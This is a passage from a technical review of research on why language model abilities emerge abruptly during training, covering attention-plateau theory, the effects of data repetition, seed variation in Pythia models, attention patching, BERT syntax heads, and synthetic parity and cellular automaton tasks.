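The escape time is the time at which the loss has fallen by a fraction ε, so that λ sinh(2λt) = ε. For large values, the inverse of sinh is close to a logarithm, which leads to

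escape time ≈ (√d·T / 2) × ln(ε·√d·T)

This version drops a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which would add less than 10 percent to the escape time in the example below. Only d is under the square root, so sequence length affects the escape time more than token dimension does. For d = 64 and ε = 0.8, doubling the sequence from 512 to 1,024 tokens multiplies the escape time by about 2.2, while doubling d instead multiplies it by about 1.5.

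### How well the formula fits the simplified layer

Zucchet and colleagues simulated the layer for many values of T and d, and fitted a power law to the results:

plateau length = 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49

Under the fitted law, doubling T multiplies the plateau's length by 2.0 and doubling d multiplies it by 1.4, so the formula gets both effects nearly right. Its estimate of the absolute time is much less accurate. For 512 tokens of dimension 64, the formula gives about 16,600 units, while the fitted law gives about 5,600.

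The linearization causes most of this error. It assumes that α grows in proportion to 1 + Δa, when it actually grows roughly in proportion to e^Δa until it gets large. Putting e^Δa back into the equations gives a better estimate, although Zucchet and colleagues don't make this calculation. The growth rates become λe^Δa for w and λwe^Δa for Δa. Dividing the second by the first shows that Δa = w²/2, and the time until both variables shoot upward is then

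(1/λ) × ∫ e^(−w²/2) dw = √(π/2) × √d·T ≈ 1.25 × √d·T

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. In the example this is about 5,100 units, within 10 percent of the fitted law. The logarithm has also disappeared, leaving exponents of 1 for T and 0.5 for d, very close to the fitted 0.99 and 0.49. The same approximation gives the course of training:

| Time | w | Δa | Weight on the relevant token | Total fall in loss |
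|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.20% | 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.27% | 0.06% |
| 4,000 | 1.22 | 0.75 | 0.41% | 0.13% |
| 5,000 | 2.23 | 2.48 | 2.3% | 1.3% |

After 4,000 units, most of the way through the plateau, the loss has fallen by barely a tenth of a percent, but the attention weight on the relevant token has doubled. Tracking that weight would therefore give an earlier warning than tracking the loss, provided that the token were known in advance.

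The derivation assumes that W starts at exactly zero and that each step uses the whole data distribution. Zucchet and colleagues tested the reduced equations on training runs that met neither assumption, with W starting at random values and batches of 32 examples. The equations still closely followed the loss, the attention weight and w in all five runs.

Learning continues after the drop. To put 99 percent of the weight on one token out of 512, the layer needs a Δa of about 10.8, and the factor α(1 − α) in the growth rate shrinks as α approaches 1. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) studies this late stage in a related model with more varied inputs and finds that the loss eventually falls as the one-third power of training time, so halving it takes eight times as long. In Pythia models, the scores of some attention heads also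 grew at about this rate late in training. The softmax function can thus produce both an abrupt drop and the smooth decline that follows.

### Two kinds of repetition

Zucchet and colleagues used the same equations to study repeated data. They distinguish repetition within a sequence from repetition across training examples. Their example is the Harry Potter books. The name "Harry Potter" appears many times in one chapter, which is repetition in context. It also appears more often than "Sirius Black" across the series, which is repetition across samples.

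To model repetition in context, they put the relevant token in B positions instead of one. The layer then starts with B/T of its attention on that token, which speeds up both w and Δa. The plateau follows

plateau length = 1.51 × (T/B)^0.99 × d^0.49

so showing the token twice is about as good as halving the length of the sequence. This may help reconcile the model with Aoyama's formula, in which longer contexts bring induction heads in fewer steps, because T/B doesn't rise if repeats become more common as the context grows.

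For repetition across samples, they replaced the relevant token with one special token in a fraction p of the sequences. The layer gets extra practice on that token and learns the corresponding part of W* first. If d is 64 and p is 0.2, this part initially gets 17 times as strong a training signal as any other direction. Knowing one part of the map is enough to make attention to the right position useful, so Δa starts to grow sooner. The better attention then speeds up learning of the remaining parts. The fitted law is

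plateau length = 2.15 × (√d·T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²))^1.02

With p = 0, the denominator is 1 and the plateau depends on √d·T as before. As p approaches 1, the denominator approaches √d and the plateau stops depending on the dimension, because the layer has only one token to learn about. For d = 64, repeating the special token in 10 percent of sequences shortens the plateau by a factor of about 1.2. The factor rises to about 1.8 at 20 percent and 3.3 at 40 percent. Below about 3 percent, the formula predicts no benefit.

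The gain is temporary because, once the attention is right, the model learns little more from the repeated token, which still takes up a fraction p of the examples. The other directions then improve more slowly than they would without repetition. A full transformer can also overfit by learning a rule that works for the repeated cases and fails elsewhere. The simplified layer does not have this problem because the correct W* is the best solution with or without repetition.

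*How does data shape learning?* (Zucchet, 2025) describes the same early benefit in a 44-million-parameter transformer that learned facts about invented people. The model left its plateau sooner when some people appeared much more often than others in training, even though the test covered everyone equally. Zucchet suggests that language models may learn to recall facts sooner because internet text is skewed in this way.

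### The same task in a full transformer

Zucchet and colleagues next trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer. They moved the relevant token to a random position in each sequence and marked it with an extra number, so the model had to use the tokens' content to find it. They also replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, the kind of optimizer developers normally use for transformers.

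The loss still stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply. Longer sequences and higher dimensions still lengthened the plateau, and repetition in context still shortened it. However, the fitted law was different:

plateau length = 0.76 × d^1.29 × T^0.80 × B^(−0.80)

In the simplified layer, the length of the sequence had the larger exponent. In the transformer, the dimension did. Further tests with one-layer, one-head transformers help explain the change:

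| Model | Effect of doubling T | Effect of doubling d |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified layer | × 2.0 | × 1.4 |
| One-layer transformer, stochastic gradient descent | × 2.1 | × 2.7 |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | × 1.5 | × 2.5 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | × 1.7 | × 2.4 |

Training the transformers with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam restores roughly the predicted effect of T, so Adam seems to be the main reason that sequence length matters less in them. This is probably because Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which partly compensates for the tiny gradients that cause the plateau in the simplified layer. On the hardest versions of the task, Adam was up to almost 100 times faster than stochastic gradient descent.

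The choice of optimizer doesn't explain the effect of d, which is far stronger than predicted in all three transformers. Making the task more like the theoretical one doesn't bring the exponents closer to the predictions either. When Zucchet and colleagues fixed the position of the relevant token, as in the simplified layer, the exponent for T fell from 0.58 to 0.29, further from the predicted value of about 1. With the position fixed, a transformer can learn to use position information for every sequence, and learning this shortcut is apparently less sensitive to length than learning to recognize the extra number.

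Model size had a smaller effect. Doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12 percent, and doubling the number of layers lengthened it by about 4 percent. In Pythia, by contrast, larger models acquire abilities earlier on average. The researchers did not adjust the learning rate for each size, so a better rate for the larger models might have removed the delay.

For repetition across samples, no power law fitted the transformer's results well. More repetition generally made the loss drop sooner, especially at high dimensions. But the speed of the drop varied greatly with p, so it was hard to say when the plateau had ended. To get a usable measurement, Zucchet and colleagues had to mark the end of the plateau at a higher loss in these runs than in the others.

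### Associative recall

The last task was closer to what language models do. The model gets a list of key-value pairs, then one of the keys again as a query. Given the pairs Y I, A X, U R, Z Y and C A, followed by the query Z, it should answer Y. The pairings change with each sequence, so the model can't memorize them. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, which needs sparse attention in two layers.

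Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on the task. Accuracy stayed near zero and then rose steeply. Although the model had to learn two sparse patterns, there was only one jump, because the patterns developed at the same time. The number of steps needed to reach 5 percent accuracy followed

steps = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

With a vocabulary of 256 tokens, this gives about 22,000 steps for 16 pairs and 107,000 for 32. Doubling the number of pairs makes learning take almost five times as long, while doubling the vocabulary makes it take only 1.7 times as long.

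Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent for pairs is so high because the two attention layers depend on each other, and that each adds about 1 to it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* supports this idea by proving that, in a simplified two-layer model, the time for an induction head to form grows as N², where N is the number of pairs. The output map develops first, as w does in the single layer. At that point each attention layer passes on only about 1/N of the useful signal. The signal for learning to match the query to a key must pass through both layers, so its strength is about 1/N². Once the model has learned the matching, the earlier layer quickly learns to link each value to its key.

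The 5 percent threshold may also make the fitted exponent of 2.25 slightly too high. A model that picks a random value from a list of N pairs is right about once in N tries, so with 16 pairs it scores about 6 percent and passes the threshold without any recall. If this happened in runs with short lists, their recorded times would be too short, and the rise in time with the number of pairs would look too steep.

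Repetition in context made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across samples up to twice as fast, measured on test data with no repeats. The larger gain from repetition in context is consistent with the strong dependence on the number of pairs. Too much repetition in context led to overfitting. If the query's pair appears several times, the model can answer correctly by choosing the most common value in the list, but this rule fails when every pair appears once. Some runs with heavy repetition improved on the unrepeated test data much later, a delay that resembled grokking. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this recovery to the few unrepeated sequences left in the training data.

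### Several patterns and several plateaus

The single-layer model has one pattern to learn, so it has one plateau. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) extends this kind of model to several heads. In its task, the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, which differ in influence. By step 60, all three heads were attending to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head was attending to a different group.

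The stages were clearest when the groups differed greatly in influence. When all three had equal influence, the model learned one pattern and then the other two together. With less training data, it completed fewer stages. A forecaster would therefore need to know the context length and how useful each pattern is for prediction to say which ability the model will learn next and whether it will learn others at the same time.

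Abilities that combine patterns in sequence may take much longer to learn. In a talk, Zucchet cites a 2025 result that the time to learn a chain of sparse attention steps can grow exponentially with the chain's length, and lists the reuse of existing parts as an open question. For example, a model that already has the first two steps of a three-step skill may need to learn only the third.

Theory can predict learning times more exactly than it did for Zucchet's transformers. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) studied four-token sequences from random artificial grammars. When the grammar was dense, the loss fell in two stages. The theory predicted that their times would grow as the first and third powers of the vocabulary size, and the fitted exponents were 1.00 and 3.04. Changing only the data, by making the grammar sparse, merged the two stages into one,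 with an exponent of 0.44.

### Other explanations for the benefit of repetition

Repetition speeds up learning on other tasks too, but perhaps for a different reason. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell whether a hidden set of 6 bits out of 20 contains an even or odd number of ones. A network trained on about 16,000 examples learned the rule in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all of the roughly one million possible inputs needed more than 2,000. Because every step processed the whole data set, training on the smaller set took about 100 times less compute.

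They found a comparable speedup when the labels in the small data set were random, so the repeated examples didn't have to teach anything about the task. They attribute the speedup to chance imbalances in a small sample, which make the output layer grow faster and so speed up learning in the layer before it. In Zucchet's model, one part of the network also speeds up another, but the repeated token helps by teaching part of the correct map. In Liu's experiments, changing the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers removed much of the advantage of small data sets. The benefit of repetition may therefore depend on how well a developer has already tuned those settings.

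The advantage can also disappear with enough training. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), an arithmetic study that helped motivate Zucchet's work, reports that models learned to find greatest common divisors sooner when a small set of examples came up more often than the rest, but that models trained without this favored set eventually did about as well.

In language model pretraining, repetition usually means showing whole documents again. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites evidence that up to about four passes over a data set are as good as new text, with diminishing returns after that. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repetition eventually hurt performance under every learning-rate schedule it tested, though a constant rate allowed the most repetition before this happened. These studies measure general performance, so they don't show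 whether repetition made a particular ability appear earlier.

They do point to a problem for forecasts from small runs. Suppose that 5 percent of the training text comes from a small, high-quality collection. A short trial run may go through the collection once, while the full run goes through it 50 times. Because of this difference in repetition, the trial can give the wrong plateau length even if it uses the same mixture and the theory is correct.

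### What the theory predicted

The theory correctly predicted the direction of most effects. Longer sequences and more varied data delayed the drop in the transformers, and repetition made it happen sooner. Baherwani and colleagues also found that context length was the main influence on plateau length in most of their artificial tasks, although they note that a very short context can lengthen the plateau by leaving out information the model needs.

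The exponents for the simplified layer did not hold for the two-layer transformer, and an error in an exponent causes prediction errors that grow quickly with extrapolation. If the token dimension rises 16-fold, the law for the simplified layer predicts a plateau about 4 times as long, while the law fitted to the two-layer transformer predicts one about 36 times as long.

A developer could instead measure the exponents on easy versions of a task, using the intended model and optimizer, and extrapolate to harder versions. This is plausible because the power laws fit well, but Zucchet and colleagues fitted them to completed runs and did not use them to predict harder ones. Some of the hardest runs also ended after 50,000 steps without a drop, so the data lack some of the longest plateaus.

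Applying the method to a real ability would be harder still. In the artificial tasks, the researchers chose the values of T, d and B. For an ability such as three-digit addition, nobody knows how many tokens a head would have to select from, what number would correspond to d, or how often ordinary text repeats the relevant pattern. The model also has no term for capacity. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that most reported cases of emergence in large models involve a threshold in total compute, which increases with both model size and training length, and that their theory addresses only training length.

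## Attention patterns in repeated Pythia training runs

Zucchet's equations describe a task that researchers designed, so they knew the right attention pattern in advance. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same kind of event in language models trained on ordinary text. They found that some abilities appear when a few heads acquire new attention patterns, and that the training step at which this happens varies widely between seeds.

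### Four prompts and ten runs per size

The experiment used the ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token.

| Task | Prompt | Right token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A string of numbers, then the same string without its last number | The missing number |
| In-context repetition | Text that contains the tokens "atten" and "tion", then "atten" again | "tion" |
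| Pattern completion | A numbered list, up to the start of the next item | The next number |
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |

The last task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small solves it. The paper found 26 heads that contribute, including "name-mover" heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

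Baherwani and colleagues counted a run as having an ability if the right token was the most probable one at the final checkpoint. To find when the ability first appeared, they tested the middle one of the run's 154 checkpoints, discarded the half that could not contain the change, and repeated the process on the other half. This takes about eight tests per run instead of 154. The search works only if models keep an ability once they gain it, which they checked.

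### Random times within a run

All ten runs at both 160 million and 410 million parameters solved the copying prompt, while some smaller models never did. The successful runs learned to solve it at points scattered throughout training, and larger models learned earlier on average.

In-context repetition appeared early, even in small models. Larger models learned to continue numbered lists sooner than smaller ones, although all trained on the same text. Indirect object identification was harder, and runs at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) often lacked it even at the end of training.

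A larger model therefore has a better chance of learning early, but its size doesn't determine exactly when it will. Suppose a small model acquires an ability at a random step between 20,000 and 120,000, and a larger one at a random step between 10,000 and 90,000. The larger model learns it 20,000 steps earlier on average, but if one of each is trained, the small model will still be first about 31 percent of the time. Averages also leave out runs that never acquire the ability, so the average for a small model makes it look faster than it is.

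*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the study, describes one 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the right number in the copying task stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between two neighboring checkpoints. According to the post, all runs of a given size had similar training losses, so it would not have been possible to tell from the loss which ones had the ability.

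Neighboring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7 percent of the run. The jump is therefore sudden compared with the full run, but a smooth rise over 800 steps would look the same as a jump within ten steps. The spacing matters more for early abilities, because the amount of training a model has had doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Baherwani and colleagues also trained their own 160-million-parameter models and tested them every ten steps, but those runs lasted only 5,000 steps, and none of the models learned to copy the string.

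Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences in timing to the models' initial weights, but the ten runs can't establish this. As van der Wal and colleagues explain, each seed also changed how the training program shuffled documents and packed them into sequences. The same collection includes 160-million-parameter runs that change only the initial weights or only the data order, which could help separate the two causes.

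### Does a larger model always learn earlier?

The trend may not continue far beyond 410 million parameters. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple tasks. On each task, learning stopped getting faster above a certain model size. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned indirect object identification fastest, while the learning curves of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models were more like that of the 160-million-parameter model. The study had only one run per size, so chance could have affected the order, although it is less likely to have slowed both of the largest models.

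Some attention patterns also form at much more regular times than the copying ability. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured how much attention heads gave to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. Strong previous-token heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all the models, slightly earlier in the larger ones. The training step alone explained 95 percent of the variation in the strongest head's score. The heads' positions were much less consistent than their timing, with the layer differing between seeds.

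One plausible reason for the contrast is that the previous token helps with almost every prediction, so every run is constantly trained to use it. Long repeated strings of numbers are rarer. The measurements also differ. Trott averaged attention over ten stories, while Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt to determine when an ability appeared. With a single prompt, a small quirk of one model can delay the right answer by thousands of training steps.

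### One prompt per task

Baherwani and colleagues chose single prompts because the timing of the jump varied between prompts for the same task, even within one run. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from how each model handles a particular prompt. They suggest that a model may learn a copying method all at once but learn to apply it to different inputs at different times.

To test this, they found the 16 heads that mattered most for each of several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, then counted how many each pair of prompts shared. On average, two prompts shared about 6 of their 16 heads, versus about 1.5 expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 10 heads in one run to 2, barely above chance, in another. The prompts therefore seem to share part of a mechanism in most runs, but the evidence for a single copying mechanism is modest.

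The check also weakens the finding that all ten of the largest models could copy. It included only the seven runs that solved every copying prompt. The other three solved the original prompt but failed at least one of the additional ones. A forecast that a 410-million-parameter model will "learn to copy" could therefore be right or wrong depending on the string used to test it.

The scoring rule matters just as much for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 percent of test sentences, but that the right name's average probability is only 49 percent. Other words, such as "the" or "his", can also follow a phrase like "gave a drink to". A model can therefore favor the right name over the other name and still not rank it first among all words.

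Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, compared only the two names and got very different timings. Their 160-million-parameter Pythia model chose the right name only 32 percent of the time at step 2,000, which is below chance, but soon recovered. At the low point, neither name was a likely answer, with average ranks of about 15 for the repeated name and 29 for the right one. Looking only at the most probable token would have missed both the dip and the recovery. The nine other 160-million-parameter runs they tested also fell below 50 percent, so the dip was consistent across seeds.

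### Copying attention patterns between checkpoints

To find out what changes when an ability appears, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had it with the one just before. They used attention patching, which runs one model with attention patterns copied from another:

1. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record each head's attention pattern.
2. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replace one head's pattern with the recorded one.
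3. Measure how much the probability of the right token rises, and repeat for every head.
4. Discard heads that mainly moved their attention to the first token.
5. Rank the remaining heads by their gain, then patch the top K together, with K up to 16.

Patching changes only the weights in the average. If a head gives the relevant token a weight of 0.05 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.80 in the later one, patching makes that token's share of the head's output 16 times as large. The earlier checkpoint still supplies the token's vector and all the layers that process the head's output. If the earlier model had not yet learned to represent the token or use the result, patching would achieve little.

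In the 410-million-parameter run described above, patching two heads recovered most of the rise in the probability of the right number. One head attended to the previous token and the other to the number to copy, as in an induction circuit. Before the jump, both heads had spread their attention roughly evenly.

On the other three tasks, patching also recovered most of the gain, and patching more heads helped more. On indirect object identification, one head had been giving much of its weight to "John" and now gave most of it to "Mary". Its attention had initially pointed to the wrong word, whereas attention in Zucchet's model starts out even.

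Step 4 removes a large share of the heads. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, so they contribute little information about the rest of the text. Baherwani and colleagues excluded a head if its weight on the first token had increased at every position in the prompt. Their chance figures for the copying test imply that this left between about 120 and 270 of the 384 heads in each 410-million-parameter run. Some of the excluded heads had been among the most influential, so the interpretable patterns are only part of what changed.

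They also used the same prompt to rank the heads and measure the recovery, which favors heads that happen to help with that prompt. Ranking heads on one set of prompts and patching them on another would better estimate their importance to the general ability.

### Was attention the bottleneck?

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning attention patterns is the bottleneck for these abilities. The patching results are good evidence that the patterns were the last important part the model learned. They are weaker evidence that attention was the bottleneck throughout the preceding plateau, because the earlier checkpoint was at most 1,000 steps from having the ability, and the other weights may have become ready only shortly before that checkpoint.

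Zucchet's simplified layer shows how much the timing of a patch can matter. With 512 tokens of dimension 64, suppose we put all the attention on the relevant token but leave the output map as it is. The loss becomes ½ × (1 − w/8)², where w is how well the layer has learned the output map. Using the values of w from the earlier table gives:

| Time of patch | Fall in loss without the patch | Fall in loss with the patch |
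|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.06% | 19% |
| 4,000 | 0.13% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 1.3% | 48% |

Patching in the correct attention pattern just before the loss drops removes nearly half of the loss. Early in the plateau, the same patch removes only 6 percent, because the output map is also poor. A researcher who tested only the later point would overestimate how much of the delay was due to attention alone.

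Dahiya and Blondin compared checkpoints much further apart. In the finished Pythia models, they identified the head that most lowered the probability of the repeated name, "John" in the example. They copied that head's parameters into the checkpoint where the model did worst, more than 140,000 steps earlier. The odds below are for the right name against the repeated one, calculated from the average difference in their log probabilities.

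| Model | Odds before | Odds after | Share of the gap to the finished model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.47 | 2.3 | 35% |
| 410 million parameters | 0.50 | 6.5 | 68% |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.58 | 2.7 | 41% |

Transplanting one head reversed the early model's preference at all three sizes, which suggests that much of the early model could already use that head. But at two of the sizes, most of the gap remained. The transplant also included the parameters that determine what the head outputs, so it does not isolate the effect of attention.

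In the 160-million-parameter model, the head's attention pattern seems to have developed before most of its effect on the output. Its attention to the second "John" rose from 0.9 percent to 85 percent between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and was 93 percent at the end of training. Its direct effect on the score for "John" was close to zero at step 2,000 and only about a fifth of its final size at step 3,000.

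Attention patterns also contributed to the early model's errors. Dahiya and Blondin found a group of attention heads that copied the repeated name to the output. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from other sentences improved the model's preference for the correct name at every size. The models learned to copy a name before they learned to suppress it when it was wrong. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying came first.

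Information about the repetition was available before the models could use it. *Detection Without Suppression* reports that a simple classifier could tell with 99 percent accuracy whether a name was repeated, using the 160-million-parameter model's internal vectors. The model chose the right name only 41 percent of the time. But the classifier was also about 89 percent accurate on an untrained model, so most of this information did not depend on training.

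Patching can't forecast an ability by itself, because the patterns come from a checkpoint that already has the ability. Taking them from a finished run with another seed would be difficult, since the corresponding heads may be in different places. A forecaster would instead need to recognize a useful pattern while it was still forming.

### Syntax heads in BERT

An earlier study, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), found an attention pattern that did appear before the ability it supported. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, from three random seeds. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured how often a word's strongest attention pointed to the word it depends on.

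This score rose abruptly at about the same time in all three runs, at the start of a steep drop in loss between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the models improved suddenly on BLiMP, a grammar test that pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one and checks which the model assigns a higher probability. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures.

They then changed the training itself, which is a stronger test than patching a finished checkpoint. They added a term to the loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words, or rewarded it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

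| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the pattern removed the sudden gain in grammar and lowered the final score. But guessing gives 50 percent on BLiMP, so the suppressed models still had about 70 percent of the ordinary models' advantage over chance. They evidently handled much of the grammar in other ways. The penalty used to suppress the pattern may also have harmed the models more broadly, because grammatically related words help predict a hidden word in many ways.

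Rewarding the pattern sped up early progress but led to a worse final loss and did not improve grammar. If the missing attention pattern had been the only obstacle, supplying it early should have helped more. Chen and colleagues argue that the pattern competes with other useful strategies, which would explain why a short delay did no harm.

Monitoring these heads would have given some warning of the jump in grammatical ability. It would have been less useful for predicting how good the model's grammar would become, because Chen and colleagues found no correlation across seeds between the strength of the attention pattern and the model's abilities.

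## Parity and cellular automaton tasks and how far their results carry over

In the Pythia experiments, Baherwani and colleagues could identify useful attention patterns only after a model had learned them. For the second half of their study, they trained small transformers on two artificial tasks with known correct patterns, which let them vary a pattern's length and density and measure the effect on learning. The results are clear within each task, but several reverse from one task to the other.

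### The linear map task

The model gets S random bits and has to write S more. Each output bit is the parity of s chosen input bits, which is 0 if an even number of them are ones and 1 if an odd number are. In matrix form,

output = A × input (mod 2)

where A is an S × S grid of zeros and ones with exactly s ones in each row. A stays the same throughout a training run. Here is an example with S = 4, s = 2 and the input 1 0 1 1:

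| Output bit | Input bits it depends on | Their values | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First and third | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Second | Second and fourth | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third | First and second | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | First and fourth | 1, 1 | 0 |

The full training sequence is 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0. A never appears in the training data, so the model has to learn from many such sequences which input bits affect each output.

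In parity tasks, the loss should barely fall until the model attends to all the input bits that determine an output. A head that attends to the first input bit but misses the third can't help predict the first output, because the third bit is random and makes 0 and 1 equally likely.

In the standard setting, with S = 16 and s = 3, a one-layer transformer's loss fell in sharp drops separated by plateaus. Baherwani and colleagues tracked each output bit separately and found that each drop came from learning one row of A. A learned row lowers the average loss by only about 0.02. In one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from nearly uniform attention to together attending to the right bits for one row. Runs with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

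Difficulty depended on both the number of input bits, S, and the number of those bits that determined each output, s. With S = 8, the model could learn any pattern. With S = 16, it struggled most when s was about 8. With S = 32, it learned almost no patterns in 10,000 steps except those with s = 1 or s = 32.

The number of possible sets may explain part of this. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million to choose 16 out of 32. When s = 32, all rows of A are identical, so all output bits are equal, and a model can get every bit after the first right by copying the previous one. Success at s = 32 is therefore poor evidence that dense attention patterns are easy to learn.

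### The cellular automaton task

A cellular automaton is a row of colored cells that all change at once, over and over, by the same rule. In this task, a cell's new color depends on its current color and those of its two neighbors. A lookup table gives the new color for every combination, so with four colors it has 4³ = 64 entries.

The model processes the successive states as one long sequence. The correct attention pattern is simple. To predict a cell, the model must attend to the tokens S − 1, S and S + 1 places back, where S is now the number of cells. But in the main experiment, each sequence followed one of 256 lookup tables, with no label identifying the table, so the model also had to infer the rule from the earlier states.

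As Baherwani and colleagues increased S from 4 to 256, the loss curves changed from smooth to abrupt and the plateau grew longer. At S = 512, no model made progress in 10,000 steps, even though the rules were no more complicated. The number of lookup tables and applying a table several times between states both had little effect on the length of the plateau.

A plateau counted as over when the loss fell below 1.3. Guessing among four colors gives a loss of 1.39, so this threshold marks when a model starts to learn the task, which can be long before it masters it. The comparison across state widths is also confounded, because every batch had the same number of tokens and a sequence with 512 cells per state is 128 times as long as one with 4. The models with the widest states therefore trained on far fewer sequences, and examples of fewer rules, at each step, which may explain some of the delay.

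### Supplying the attention pattern

If a model plateaus because it struggles to find the right tokens, directing its attention to them should shorten the plateau. Gopalani and Hu had tested this on a simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer gets 16 numbers and writes the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. The model learned the first output, a copy of the first number, early, while the other outputs stayed on the plateau.

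Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 made the model learn sooner, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made it learn later. They also retrained the model with some parts fixed at their final values from the start. Fixing the attention layer and the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens and positions, removed the plateau. Fixing the MLP layer did not, and neither did fixing the embeddings together with the output layer. Removing the plateau therefore required the attention pattern in particular. Most of these experiments used attention without softmax, so softmax can't be the only cause of such plateaus.

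Baherwani and colleagues instead added a constant to the correct tokens' attention scores before the softmax. For example, if a head starts with equal scores for 16 tokens, adding 3 to three of those scores raises the three tokens' combined weight from 19 to 82 percent. On the linear map with S = 16 and s = 8, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the added constant learned the task in under 1,000. On the automaton task, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of the number of cells, even at S = 512.

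The automaton result is more informative than the parity result. Nearly all the difficulty of a parity problem is in choosing the right bits, so revealing them would help almost any learner. In the automaton task, a model shown which positions matter still has to infer which of 256 rules applies, yet it began learning almost immediately. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) cites work that found abrupt gains on parity in several kinds of neural network, which suggests that such gains are not specific to attention.

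Like attention patching, this test can show that attention patterns cause delay but can't forecast an ability, because it requires knowing the right pattern beforehand.

### Conclusions that reverse between the two tasks

Baherwani and colleagues also varied the design of the network:

| Change | Linear map | Cellular automaton |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer in place of a transformer | About ten times faster | Worse |
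| 128 heads of dimension 1 | Learns quickly | Slower, with a slightly higher final loss |
| More layers | No benefit, and models with 8 or 12 layers fail | Better, when there are many rules |

MLP-Mixer replaces attention with learned weights between positions, and these weights are the same for every input. This suits the linear map, where each output always depends on the same positions. In the automaton task, MLP-Mixer has to learn the three-cell window separately at every position, while attention can learn to look one state back once and apply that everywhere.

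Heads of dimension 1 can attend to a fixed position but can't carry much information, such as the information about the rule that the automaton task requires. Depth helps with that task because the model must first infer the rule and then apply it. For the linear map, Baherwani and colleagues suspect that stacking attention layers makes it harder to express a single sparse pattern.

The larger Pythia models have more layers and learned earlier on average. This fits poorly with the linear map results, which on their own suggest that extra layers delay new abilities. Those results also suggest replacing the transformer with MLP-Mixer, but this is unlikely to work for language, because many useful patterns depend on content. An induction head has to find the earlier occurrence of a token wherever it is, and fixed weights between positions can't do that. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that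 such patterns may behave differently from the positional ones in their tasks.

Even their main finding, that longer contexts delay learning, may not carry over directly. For real text, Aoyama's formula predicts that induction heads will form in 16 percent fewer steps if the context doubles while the number of tokens per batch stays the same, as in the automaton experiment.

The 10,000-step limit is another problem for forecasting, because a run that fails by then looks the same whether the model needed 12,000 steps or could never have succeeded. Allen-Zhu similarly warns that a model that fails a synthetic test at one level of difficulty might still learn the skill with unlimited training.

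### Training on artificial data before text

Other researchers have looked for a more direct link to language by training a model first on artificial data and then on text, a method called pre-pretraining. If the model then learns language faster, it must have learned something useful from data that contain no language.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models first on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. The best one, k-Shuffle Dyck, has strings made of many types of bracket. Every opening bracket must eventually close, but pairs may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. A 1-billion-parameter model that started with this language needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match the loss of an ordinary model trained on 1.63 billion, about a third fewer.

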